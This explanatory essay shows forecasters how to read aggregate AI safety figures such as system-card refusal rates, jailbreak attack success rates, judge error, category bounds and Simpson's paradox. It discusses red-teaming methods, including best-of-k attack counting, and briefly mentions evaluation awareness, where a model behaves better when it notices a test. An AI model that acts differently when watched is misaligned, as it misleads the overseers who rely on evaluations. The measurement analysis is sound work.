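# How forecasters should use aggregate safety statistics as evidence about AI risk

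## What is an aggregate safety statistic, and what is it evidence of?

An aggregate safety statistic is one number that summarises many separate observations about the safety of AI systems. For example, a company may test a language model on thousands of harmful requests and publish only the share that the model handled badly. Another example is a database's count of the AI incidents reported in the news in a year. Forecasters use such numbers because outsiders often have no other quantitative evidence about how dangerous a model is. How much a statistic should change a forecast depends a good deal on details that its publisher has withheld.

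### Failure rates, benchmark scores and incident counts

Most failure rates come from developers, who publish them in system cards, the documents that report a model's capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without helping. That share was 94.67 per cent through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53 per cent on the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt. Each figure combines results from 16 policy areas and seven languages. The failure rates were therefore 5.33 and 0.47 per cent, which means the model failed about eleven times as often through the API as on claude.ai.

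Some tests use jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The usual figure for these tests is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals in a test for which a judge decided that an attack had succeeded, under a stated counting rule. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The headline figure in OpenAI's announcement *Path to Astra* is that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that a model did not refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates are 8.5 per cent for Astra and 41 per cent for Sol.

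A mean benchmark score averages a model's results over a fixed set of questions or tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes one called AA-Omniscience, which tests factual reliability with 6,000 questions in six domains. Right answers add to the score, wrong ones subtract from it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The index runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many right answers as wrong, so a model that answers everything and gets half wrong scores the same as one that never answers. Scores also depend on how the tester treats refusals. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, one that counted every refusal as a failure and one that included answers from a fallback model.

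Incident counts tally harms or near misses that somebody noticed and wrote about. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 for 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 for 2024. An OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The gap comes largely from differences in method. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which Stanford HAI describes as skewed towards English-language media and high-visibility cases, whereas the OECD runs an automated pipeline over news in many languages. Both series are climbing steeply, which could reflect more dangerous systems, but wider use or keener reporting would also raise the counts.

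### Why the detail is missing

One reason for reporting aggregates is privacy. To measure how often its filters block legitimate security work, Anthropic had a language model grade a sample of real user traffic, using an aggregation method meant to keep individual users' conversations private. Another reason is security, since a list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. Space is also a factor. The Fable 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long, and its main table of harmful requests still gives only one overall rate per model and setting.

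The law also partly protects commercial secrecy. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable models, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The text, hosted by the legal publisher Counsel Stack, exempts those reports from public records requests. The office must produce a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. CalMatters (2025) noted that the report will not identify the models involved, and that the law lets companies redact their own disclosures to protect trade secrets.

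Developers also choose which safety results to publish. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine common safety and responsibility benchmarks. Most of the results were missing, and only one model had results on more than two benchmarks. The institute acknowledges that the companies run their own tests, but they rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

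### The figure and the forecast

An invented case will serve as the running example. A developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 in each of ten categories. The model gives harmful help on 20 of them, and the developer publishes only the overall rate of 2 per cent.

A statistic such as "two per cent of test prompts succeeded" describes what happened in a test, but whether the model will contribute to serious harm within a year depends on who uses it, what they attempt, which other safeguards could stop them and whether the model's help makes any difference to them.

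Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the steps between comparing two reported figures and judging one method better. They imagine a team whose new jailbreak method succeeds 65 per cent of the time, while an older method succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The claim that 65 is more than 40 is descriptive, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that the new method would also do better on attacks outside the test is inferential, because it treats the two numbers as estimates of some fact about the world. Statisticians call that fact the estimand; a plainer name is "target quantity". The claim that the new method is superior is evaluative, and it needs a further argument that the target quantity is the right thing to care about. In their example, a test that counts a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus" has a precise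 definition, but the resulting rate has nothing to do with safety.

Their paper is about comparisons, but the same steps apply to a single figure. A forecast adds another step, from "this model is fairly unsafe" to "this harm will happen by this date". Publishers sometimes warn readers against taking the first step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built the questions for one of its main safety tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The error rates are therefore "not representative of average production traffic" and don't measure how often the model fails in daily use.

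### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a forecaster holds before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the odds the forecaster should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if risk is high, divided by its probability if risk is low.

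Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model in the running example is high-risk, meaning it has a 20 per cent chance of contributing to serious harm within a year. Otherwise it is low-risk, and that chance is 1 per cent. Before any test result, the forecast of serious harm is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 per cent. The developer then publishes its "2 per cent" figure. The forecaster estimates that 80 per cent of low-risk models would have produced such a figure, and 40 per cent of high-risk ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, so the odds that the model is high-risk fall from 1:9 to 1:18, and the probability falls from 10 to 5.3 per cent. The forecast of serious harm falls from 2.9 to 2.0 per cent.

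That calculation uses only how often each sort of model would have achieved the figure of two, not the figure itself. A small failure rate is therefore strong evidence of safety only if high-risk models would rarely have achieved it. If the test were so easy that 72 per cent of high-risk models would have done as well, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 and the forecast would fall only from 2.9 to 2.7 per cent.

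Forecasters are usually advised to take their prior odds from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a stated population before case-specific evidence is considered. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Beck's essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, recounts a classic experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They showed participants personality descriptions and asked how likely each was to belong to an engineer. One group heard that the descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds that a given description belonged to an engineer should have been more than five times the first group's, because the prior odds were 7/3 for the second group and 3/7 for the first. The participants seemed to overlook the mix of professions and judged by the description.

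A reference class is the set of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a base rate. Sometimes the class is obvious: if 5 per cent of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random from it has a 5 per cent chance of being red-haired. Beck contrasts this with North Korean missile tests, where the frequency over the past 50 years is a reasonable starting point but not a fixed property of the world, because political decisions drive the outcome. Forecasting serious harm from a new AI model looks much more like forecasting missile tests than hair colour, and different choices of reference class can give very different priors.

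### What a summary loses

Anyone who has a developer's data can compute the summary from it, but no one can recover the data from the summary, because many different sets of results produce the same figure. More generally, no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever generated the data, a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality.

This loss of detail affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose the 20 failures could either be scattered thinly over all ten categories or bunched in the most dangerous one. The scattered pattern has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and the bunched pattern 3.2, and among low-risk models with a 2 per cent failure rate, nine in ten show the scattered pattern. The likelihood ratio of the bare figure is the average of the two with those weights, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.5, which is the value used in the calculation above. Someone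 who sees only the headline figure therefore puts the probability of high risk at 5.3 per cent, while someone at the company who can see the breakdown would put it at 2.2 per cent if the failures are scattered or 26 per cent if they are bunched. The 5.3 per cent estimate is still correct for someone who cannot tell which pattern occurred.

A summary sometimes keeps all the relevant information. Suppose the 1,000 trials are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of failure. Any particular sequence of results with 20 failures then has probability $p^{20}(1-p)^{980}$, regardless of the order. The order therefore holds no information about $p$, so "20 out of 1,000" supports the same conclusions about $p$ as the full record. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic for $p$.

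Even in this ideal case, the percentage is not sufficient without the number of trials. Suppose a forecaster is comparing a true failure rate of 3 per cent with one of 2 per cent. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, the likelihood ratio is $(0.03/0.02)^{20} \times (0.97/0.98)^{980}$, or about 0.14, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. If it fails on one of 50 prompts, the percentage is the same but the ratio is 0.91, which is very weak evidence. Real tests are further from the ideal, because prompts differ in difficulty and several may exploit the same weakness. The count is also sufficient only for $p$, the failure rate on that kind of trial, and doesn't measure how much harm a failure causes.

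### What "2 per cent" leaves out

A reader who has only the published figure from the running example cannot recover any of the following.

- The number of prompts. With rounding to a whole per cent, even a reader who somehow knew there were 1,000 could not tell 15 failures from 24.
- Which prompts failed, and in which categories. Developers sometimes fill part of this gap in prose. Anthropic puts most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 down to one area, illegal substances.
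- How many tries each prompt got. The one-shot rate is the share of prompts that fail on a single try; the best-of-k rate is the share that fail at least once in k tries, and it can be much higher. Behind both lies the elicitation probability, the chance that one particular prompt produces the unwanted behaviour on a single try, and it may vary widely from prompt to prompt.
- What the judge counted as a failure. Anthropic describes its own grading as deliberately conservative: many of the flagged responses on drugs actively discouraged use but contained procedural detail.
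- The settings of the model. The overall harmless rate of 96.34 per cent in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 pools runs with the model's extended reasoning switched on and runs with it off. Fable 5.1 is available only with reasoning on, so its 94.67 per cent comes from a different mixture.
- Whether the model recognised that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will have a lower failure rate there than in use, and OpenAI lists this among the limits on what its own alignment results can establish.

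## What does a published attack success rate count?

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or goals, for which an attack succeeds, rather than the share of all attacks that succeed, so it depends on how many attempts each goal gets. If one tester counts a goal as met after a single success in 50 attempts and another allows only one attempt, their rates for the same model can differ widely.

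### Four choices behind one number

Four choices determine what the rate estimates. The success criterion defines which responses count as model failures. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests the test should represent, such as everything a company's policy forbids or the requests criminals type. The conditions are the attacker's access, resources and information, and the settings of the model under test. The aggregation rule combines the results of several attempts at a goal into one verdict.

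Testers don't have direct access to the success criterion or the goal distribution, so they approximate the criterion with a judge and the distribution with a finite list of prompts. Either approximation can be poor.

Test conditions that look like technical details can greatly affect an attack's success rate. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated attacks in which a second language model helps to write the prompts. When they replaced that second model with a different small model and changed nothing else, one attack's average success rate on a standard set of requests rose from 27.7 to 49.0 per cent. The rates for the other six changed by 5.1 percentage points or less, so a reader could hardly have predicted the large increase.

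Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities the rates are meant to estimate. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, which would be worthless however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate is a good estimate of the quantity it is meant to estimate. Validity matters to a forecaster even when there is only one rate. A larger test reduces sampling error but does not fix either of these problems.

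### Tries, prompts and responses

Suppose the developer in the running example sampled five responses to each of its 1,000 prompts. The same 5,000 responses could then support any of these rates:

| Counting rule | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one harmful response in five | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Prompts whose first response was harmful | 7 of 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Harmful responses among all responses | 30 of 5,000 | 0.6% |
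| Prompts with at least three harmful responses in five | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% |

All four rates are legitimate, and the largest is ten times the smallest. Researchers also use the same name for different rules. In some papers, "Top-1" means the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks succeeded, and in others it means the success rate of the single best attack. If two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 goals and never on the same goal, the "Top-1" rate is 60 per cent under the first definition and 30 per cent under the second.

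Some published comparisons count successes differently for each method. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established rival, both against Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. Chouldechova and colleagues found from the description of the experiment that the team had generated 392 responses to each prompt for the new method, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged only that. For the rival, the team had generated one response per prompt. If a prompt has a 1 per cent chance of jailbreaking the model on each independent try, it will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. A gap as large as the reported one could therefore appear between two equally good methods, although the new method may still be better.

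Huang and colleagues also argued that some sampling settings leave models more vulnerable than others. In a rerun with 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 settings, the chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the responses became more varied. Over most of the range, then, the apparent vulnerability came from generating more varied responses and counting the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

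A similar problem affects a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues (2024). They gave each method about 50 tries per goal but gave their baseline, the plain harmful request with no jailbreak, only one. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline rate was 0.31 and the best method reached 0.88, while most methods scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same unmodified prompts, at a high-randomness setting, and got 0.83. Much of the best method's apparent advantage therefore probably came from the extra tries, although the two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable.

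Even when every attack gets the same number of tries, the ranking can depend on that number. He and colleagues compared 11 attacks, allowing each up to 100 calls to the model under test. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one method led another by 60.5 to 43.5 per cent after five calls but trailed it by 91.5 to 96.0 per cent after 100. They also ranked eight of the attacks by their average success rate over five models. One came last at one call, third at five calls and sixth at 100. Some of the smaller gaps are within sampling error. The leading attack stayed first at every call limit, with 40.4 per cent at one call and 99.4 per cent at 100. A large enough difference can persist when the limit changes, but a success rate means little to a reader who doesn't know how many calls were allowed.

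Developers' own figures can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The published figure counts prompts rather than the responses users receive. If one harmful response in five was enough to flag a prompt, anywhere from 4 to 20 responses could have been harmful, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 per cent. The card narrows this range only slightly, by noting that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples.

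The card also used an unusual criterion, counting a response if it was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* omits both this criterion and the five samples. It reported that in four of the 300-odd cases the model "gave a response the devs deemed harmful". Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 2*, also refers to responses, describing an internal test on a large set of harmful prompts in which the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 "at giving harmless responses". Applying that wording to the 328-prompt result would be a misreading.

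Kaur proposes a reporting template that would prevent such confusion with almost no extra work. Developers would name the unit they are counting, give the number of failures and the sample size in that unit, and state how many responses they drew per prompt. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

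### Prompts that were not harmful

A model can also score badly because the test includes requests it should answer. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts for their comparison, ten for each of 16 areas that the usage policies of large AI providers restrict. Without any jailbreak, one-shot compliance rates ranged from 31 per cent for Llama 2 7B to 52 per cent for Vicuna 7B, another open model, and reached 80 to 94 per cent in a few areas, including adult content. One of the adult-content prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and it is hard to see which policy an answer would break.

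Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, and Llama 3 refused it. Seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as generate campaign materials for different demographic groups. Llama 3 replied to that one by offering to help and asking for details, without producing any propaganda. Yet Chu and colleagues reported their highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80 per cent, for political activities.

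If two of the ten prompts in a test ask for permitted content, a model that answers those two and refuses the other eight has behaved correctly but scores a 20 per cent failure rate. A test can also make the rate too low by including many crude requests that every modern model refuses. Forecasters can check for both problems by reading even a handful of the test prompts, but they can't detect them from the headline rate alone.

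### What judge errors do to a low rate

Even with good prompts, the judge makes mistakes, and their effect on a low rate is larger than most readers would expect. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Among $N$ responses with a true failure rate $\alpha$, there are $\alpha N$ harmful responses, of which the judge flags $\text{TPR} \times \alpha N$. There are $(1-\alpha)N$ harmless ones, of which it flags $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)N$. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives the rate that the developer will report, on average:

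reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

A reader who knows the judge's error rates can run this backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If a model fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts, 100,000 responses will include 100 harmful ones. A judge that most people would call good, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01, would flag 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless responses. The reported rate would be 1,089 in 100,000, or 1.1 per cent, which is about eleven times the true rate. About 92 per cent of the flagged responses would be false alarms.

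The error also hides changes in the true rate. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.05 per cent, the reported rate falls only from 1.09 to 1.04 per cent. If the true rate rises tenfold to 1 per cent, the reported rate rises only to 1.89 per cent. A forecaster would therefore see less than a twofold difference between the published rates of a safe model and one that fails ten times as often.

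This judge overstates true rates below about 9 per cent and understates those above it, because missed failures outnumber false alarms only once the true rate passes that point. The 2 per cent in the running example would correspond to a true rate of about 1.1 per cent. If the judge's false positive rate were 2 per cent, the same published figure could come from a model that never failed.

The inverted formula is decent for high rates, but for low rates it requires an implausibly exact FPR. In the worked case, a reader who believed the FPR to be 0.9 per cent rather than 1 per cent would infer a true rate of 0.21 per cent, about double the real one, and a reader who believed it to be 1.1 per cent would get a negative rate. Estimating the FPR to within a tenth of a point would take nearly 40,000 harmless responses checked by hand. Having people review the flagged responses is much less work.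 There are 1,089 of them in the example, and a review would remove the false alarms, though it wouldn't find the ten failures that the judge missed.

The formula also assumes one response per prompt and the same error rates throughout. If an attack on a goal counts as successful when any attempt succeeds, false alarms accumulate. With 50 attempts per goal, a judge with a 1 per cent FPR and independent errors would flag about 40 per cent of goals even if the model never failed.

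A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The measured attack success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless ones on the first system, compared with 90 and 30 per cent on the second. A published claim that the judge is "80 per cent accurate on both models" would be true but would not reveal this difference.

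There is some evidence that judges make more errors on some models than on others. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) noticed that both their judges often wrongly scored one of Claude 2.1's safe habits as harmful, an error that was rare on other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the order.

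### The wording of the judge's instructions

Most judges are now language models following written instructions, so the rate may depend on how those instructions are phrased. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested this with a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and twelve versions of its instructions. The versions differed in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they gave it the persona of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all twelve versions used the same definition of harm. Six models each responded once to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and the judge assessed every response under all twelve versions.

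For the model DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3 per cent under one version of the judge's prompt to 37.5 per cent under another, a difference of 24.2 points. Phrasing alone accounted for most of that, moving the rate by as much as 20.1 points when the structure and persona were held fixed. One stricter version addressed the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", and a more lenient one as a "senior AI safety evaluator". The first produced more than double the failure rate of the second, which would be hard to predict from those phrases.

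The responses never changed, so the whole difference came from the judge. Zhang had no human labels to compare with the verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether 13 or 37 per cent is closer to the true rate. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the six models tested, so it graded some of its own responses.

The swing varied widely, and for GPT-4.1 it was only 2.1 points. By subject, it was largest for copyright, at 39.6 points, plausibly because it is debatable whether a close paraphrase does harm. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test. On chemical and biological requests, which matter far more to forecasts of catastrophe, the swing was 4.3 points, which is large relative to the average rate there of 5.5 per cent.

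The models' rankings varied less between versions than their failure rates did. DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate under all twelve versions, by at least five percentage points. The order in the middle of the table was much less stable. GLM-5 had a higher failure rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (26.6 per cent to 19.4) but a lower one under another (15.0 to 16.8). MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 changed places between versions in about half of the study's resamples of the requests, so Zhang's description of MiniMax M2 as reliably the safest seems too strong.

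### Comparisons that survive

The formula for judge error also shows when a comparison is sound. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on models A and B, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

reported A − reported B = (TPR − FPR) × (true A − true B)

If the same judge scores two models and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, then, sampling error aside, the model with the higher reported rate truly fails more often, though the reported gap is somewhat smaller than the real one. The safest comparison is therefore between two models that one developer tested with the same prompts, judge, instructions and number of tries.

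OpenAI's refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its cyber jailbreak tests are roughly this kind of comparison. The 32.5-point gap between them is wider than the largest overall swing Zhang produced for any model by rewriting the judge's instructions. If OpenAI kept the test the same for both models, forecasters can reasonably conclude that Astra refuses more of these requests than Sol. The refusal rates are less reliable as absolute figures.

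Comparing one model in two settings can be even better. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33 per cent of harmful requests through the API and 0.47 per cent on claude.ai. Even if every response were harmless, the reported failure rate would equal the judge's false positive rate (FPR), so the FPR on claude.ai was at most 0.47 per cent. If the same FPR applied to the API responses, at least 4.8 of the 5.33 points came from responses that really met Anthropic's criterion. The eleven-fold ratio between the reported rates would then be an underestimate. With an FPR of 0.3 per cent in both settings, for example, the true ratio would be about thirty. The assumption of equal FPRs is weak, however, because the API responses may well include more of the borderline cases that Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading counts as failures.

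Repeating a test on a newer model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of a developer whose training data for the new version happened to include the test, so the second score no longer measures the same thing even though the procedure is identical. They are also wary of comparing scores between subjects within one test, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts. For example, the prompts on adult content might be much easier than those on hate speech. Such comparisons are much more reliable if the prompts for each subject are a sample of what real users ask.

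Rates that two developers publish about their own models seldom meet any of these requirements. The prompts, the judge, the number of tries and the model settings usually all differ, and the documents rarely give enough detail to correct for the differences. Chouldechova and colleagues found that even academic papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. They ran new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier experiments lacked the detail needed for reanalysis. A forecaster who wants to know whether one company's model is safer than another's will learn more from even one crude outside test of both models than from the two system cards.

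## What can an average hide about categories and groups?

Even with a perfect judge and a clear counting rule, an overall failure rate is an average over many kinds of requests. Forecasters usually care most about a few of those kinds, such as requests for help with biological weapons. With a little algebra, they can use the average alone to find a limit on how often a model could be failing on them.

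### The worst case that fits the figure

Let $m$ be the overall failure rate, and let one category make up a share $w$ of the test. Write $r$ for the failure rate in that category and $s$ for the failure rate on everything else. Then

m = w × r + (1 − w) × s

The reader knows $m$ and perhaps $w$, but not $r$ or $s$. The category's rate is highest when nothing else fails. Setting $s$ to zero gives $r = m/w$, and since no rate can exceed 1,

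highest possible r = the smaller of 1 and m/w

A category's failure rate could be as low as zero whenever there are at least as many cases outside the category as there are failures in total, which is nearly always true when the overall rate is low.

In the running example, a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, an overall failure rate of 2 per cent. All 20 failures could be in one category of 100 prompts, which would then have a failure rate of 20 per cent. If a category makes up 2 per cent of the test or less, which here means at most 20 prompts, the model could have failed on every one.

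The limit is more reassuring when the rate is very low and the categories are fairly large. Anthropic's harmful-request test for Claude Fable 5.1 covered 16 policy areas. If each area had an equal share of the prompts, the 5.33 per cent failure rate through the API would allow a rate of up to 85 per cent in one area, while the 0.47 per cent rate on claude.ai would allow at most 7.5 per cent. The equal shares are a guess, and readers need the real ones to calculate these limits properly.

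Several categories can't all have their maximum failure rate at once. The running example has 20 failures, so at most four of its ten categories could have failure rates of 5 per cent or more. For categories of equal size, the share with a rate of at least $t$ is never more than $m/t$, which is a special case of Markov's inequality.

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published limits of this kind in *An Alternative to Ecological Correlation* (1953), using census tables that gave totals for each district but didn't link individual people's characteristics. They also showed that totals from smaller districts narrow the range of possible answers. A developer can narrow the range in the same way without publishing much. If the developer in the running example reported 5 failures in the half of the test that contains the most dangerous category and 15 in the other half, the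 highest possible rate for that category would fall from 20 to 5 per cent.

The economist Charles Manski developed the general approach, called partial identification. The analyst works out every value of the unknown quantity that fits the data, then adds assumptions to narrow the range. Manski explains in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) that stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible. In the running example, the data alone are consistent with any failure rate from 0 to 20 per cent for the dangerous category. Assuming that no category fails at more than twice the average rate narrows that to between 0 and 4 per cent. Assuming that all categories are alike gives exactly 2 per cent. Anyone who reads the published figure as the failure rate for dangerous requests is making the strongest of these assumptions, probably without noticing.

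The same approach works for the forecast. The earlier forecast gave a 2.0 per cent chance of serious harm within a year. That would fall to 1.4 per cent if the forecaster knew that the failures were scattered across the categories, and rise to 6.0 per cent if they were concentrated in the most dangerous one. A forecaster with no basis for estimating how often each pattern occurs should give the whole range, from 1.4 to 6.0 per cent.

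### How uneven real results are

These limits describe the worst case, and real results are usually less extreme. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how unevenly 36 open models performed within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they sorted a benchmark's questions into clusters that the model handled in similar ways, and calculated its accuracy in each cluster. Each cluster's weight grows with its size and shrinks rapidly as its accuracy departs from the benchmark average. Their score, HARMONY, is the entropy of these weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, so a score near 1 means that accuracy in most clusters is close to the average.

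The benchmarks varied a great deal in how evenly their questions were spread. To test whether this affected the averages, the team removed questions that a model treated as very similar to one another, so that no single cluster dominated. The models' accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which tests biomedical knowledge. The procedure removed up to half the questions from the least even benchmarks and as little as 5 per cent from the most even ones, so heavier pruning may account for part of the difference.

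A steady average can also hide change over time. When the team followed two models through training, HARMONY dipped and then rose while average accuracy changed only slightly. Size didn't reliably predict evenness, since larger models were less even in the Qwen and Llama families but more even in the Gemma and OLMo families. These results come from tests of knowledge and reasoning, mostly multiple-choice, and safety results could be more or less even.

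Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend publishing HARMONY beside the average score. That would help readers judge whether the average describes most of a test, but a forecaster worried about a single dangerous category needs that category's own failure rate, because HARMONY can stay high even when every failure falls there. In the running example, HARMONY is 1 if the model fails on 2 per cent of prompts in every category. It is still 0.95 if all 20 failures fall in one category, because the other nine have the same failure rate.

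Category rates can mislead too, because each is based on fewer prompts than the overall average. If a model's true failure rate is 2 per cent in all ten categories, and each category has 100 independent prompts, there is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one category will show a rate of 5 per cent or more. The worst category in a published breakdown therefore often looks worse than it is. However, a category with a true rate of 2 per cent would almost never show 20 failures in 100 prompts.

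### When the overall figures reverse a comparison

Averages can even put two models in the wrong order. Here are invented results for two models, each tested on 1,000 prompts:

| | Failures on easy prompts | Failures on hard prompts | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |
| Model B | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 103 of 1,000 (10.3%) |

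Model B fails less often than Model A on both easy and hard prompts, yet its overall failure rate is more than two and a half times A's because half of B's prompts were hard, compared with a tenth of A's. On A's mix of prompts, the rates would have been 3.9 per cent for A and 2.5 per cent for B. On B's mix, they would have been 15.5 and 10.3 per cent. B would have the lower rate on any mix given to both models.

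This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines it strictly as a comparison that goes one way in the whole population but goes the other way or shows no difference in every subgroup. In one of the paper's examples, a medical study of two kidney stone treatments, one treatment had the higher recovery rate overall, but the other did better on both small and large stones.

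Simpson's paradox can't occur between categories if two models answer the same prompts, because each category then has the same weight in both averages. It can occur in figures from different tests or from real use, such as incident counts and user complaints. For example, if security professionals prefer one model for their work, it will get harder requests than its rivals and may have a worse record even if it is the safest.

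A critic who finds one reversal will often find more, but they may not be separate pieces of evidence. In the real datasets that Yang and colleagues searched, 20 to 48 per cent of the reversals were redundant, for instance because two ways of dividing the data picked out the same records. If separating the results by language reverses a ranking of models, and separating them by country does too, the critic may have found the same reversal twice.

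Averages more often mislead in a simpler way, when a gain in one group outweighs a loss in another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small open models to show less gender bias, then tested them for bias on other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people in everyday situations. Half of the questions give enough information to answer. The other half are ambiguous, and the right answer is that it can't be determined.

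With the two halves pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. On the ambiguous questions about physical appearance, however, it fell in all three. The largest fall was in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Llama 3.1 8B, physical appearance | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 57.60% | 43.26% | −14.34 |
| Questions with enough information | 67.95% | 88.20% | +20.25 |
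| Pooled | 62.76% | 65.74% | +2.98 |

After training, the model wrongly singled out a person in about 113 more of the 788 ambiguous questions about physical appearance. It also did worse on ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. One plausible explanation is that training made the model more likely to name someone, which helps when the text contains the answer but causes errors when it doesn't. The ambiguous questions arguably matter more for forecasting discrimination, because the text doesn't support choosing anyone.

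Paraschou and colleagues call their finding an example of Simpson's paradox, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because accuracy on the other half of the questions rose along with the pooled figure. The distinction matters because a fixed set of prompts rules out Simpson's paradox but doesn't stop a pooled figure from hiding a loss. These models answered the same questions before and after training, and the pooled figure still hid the loss.

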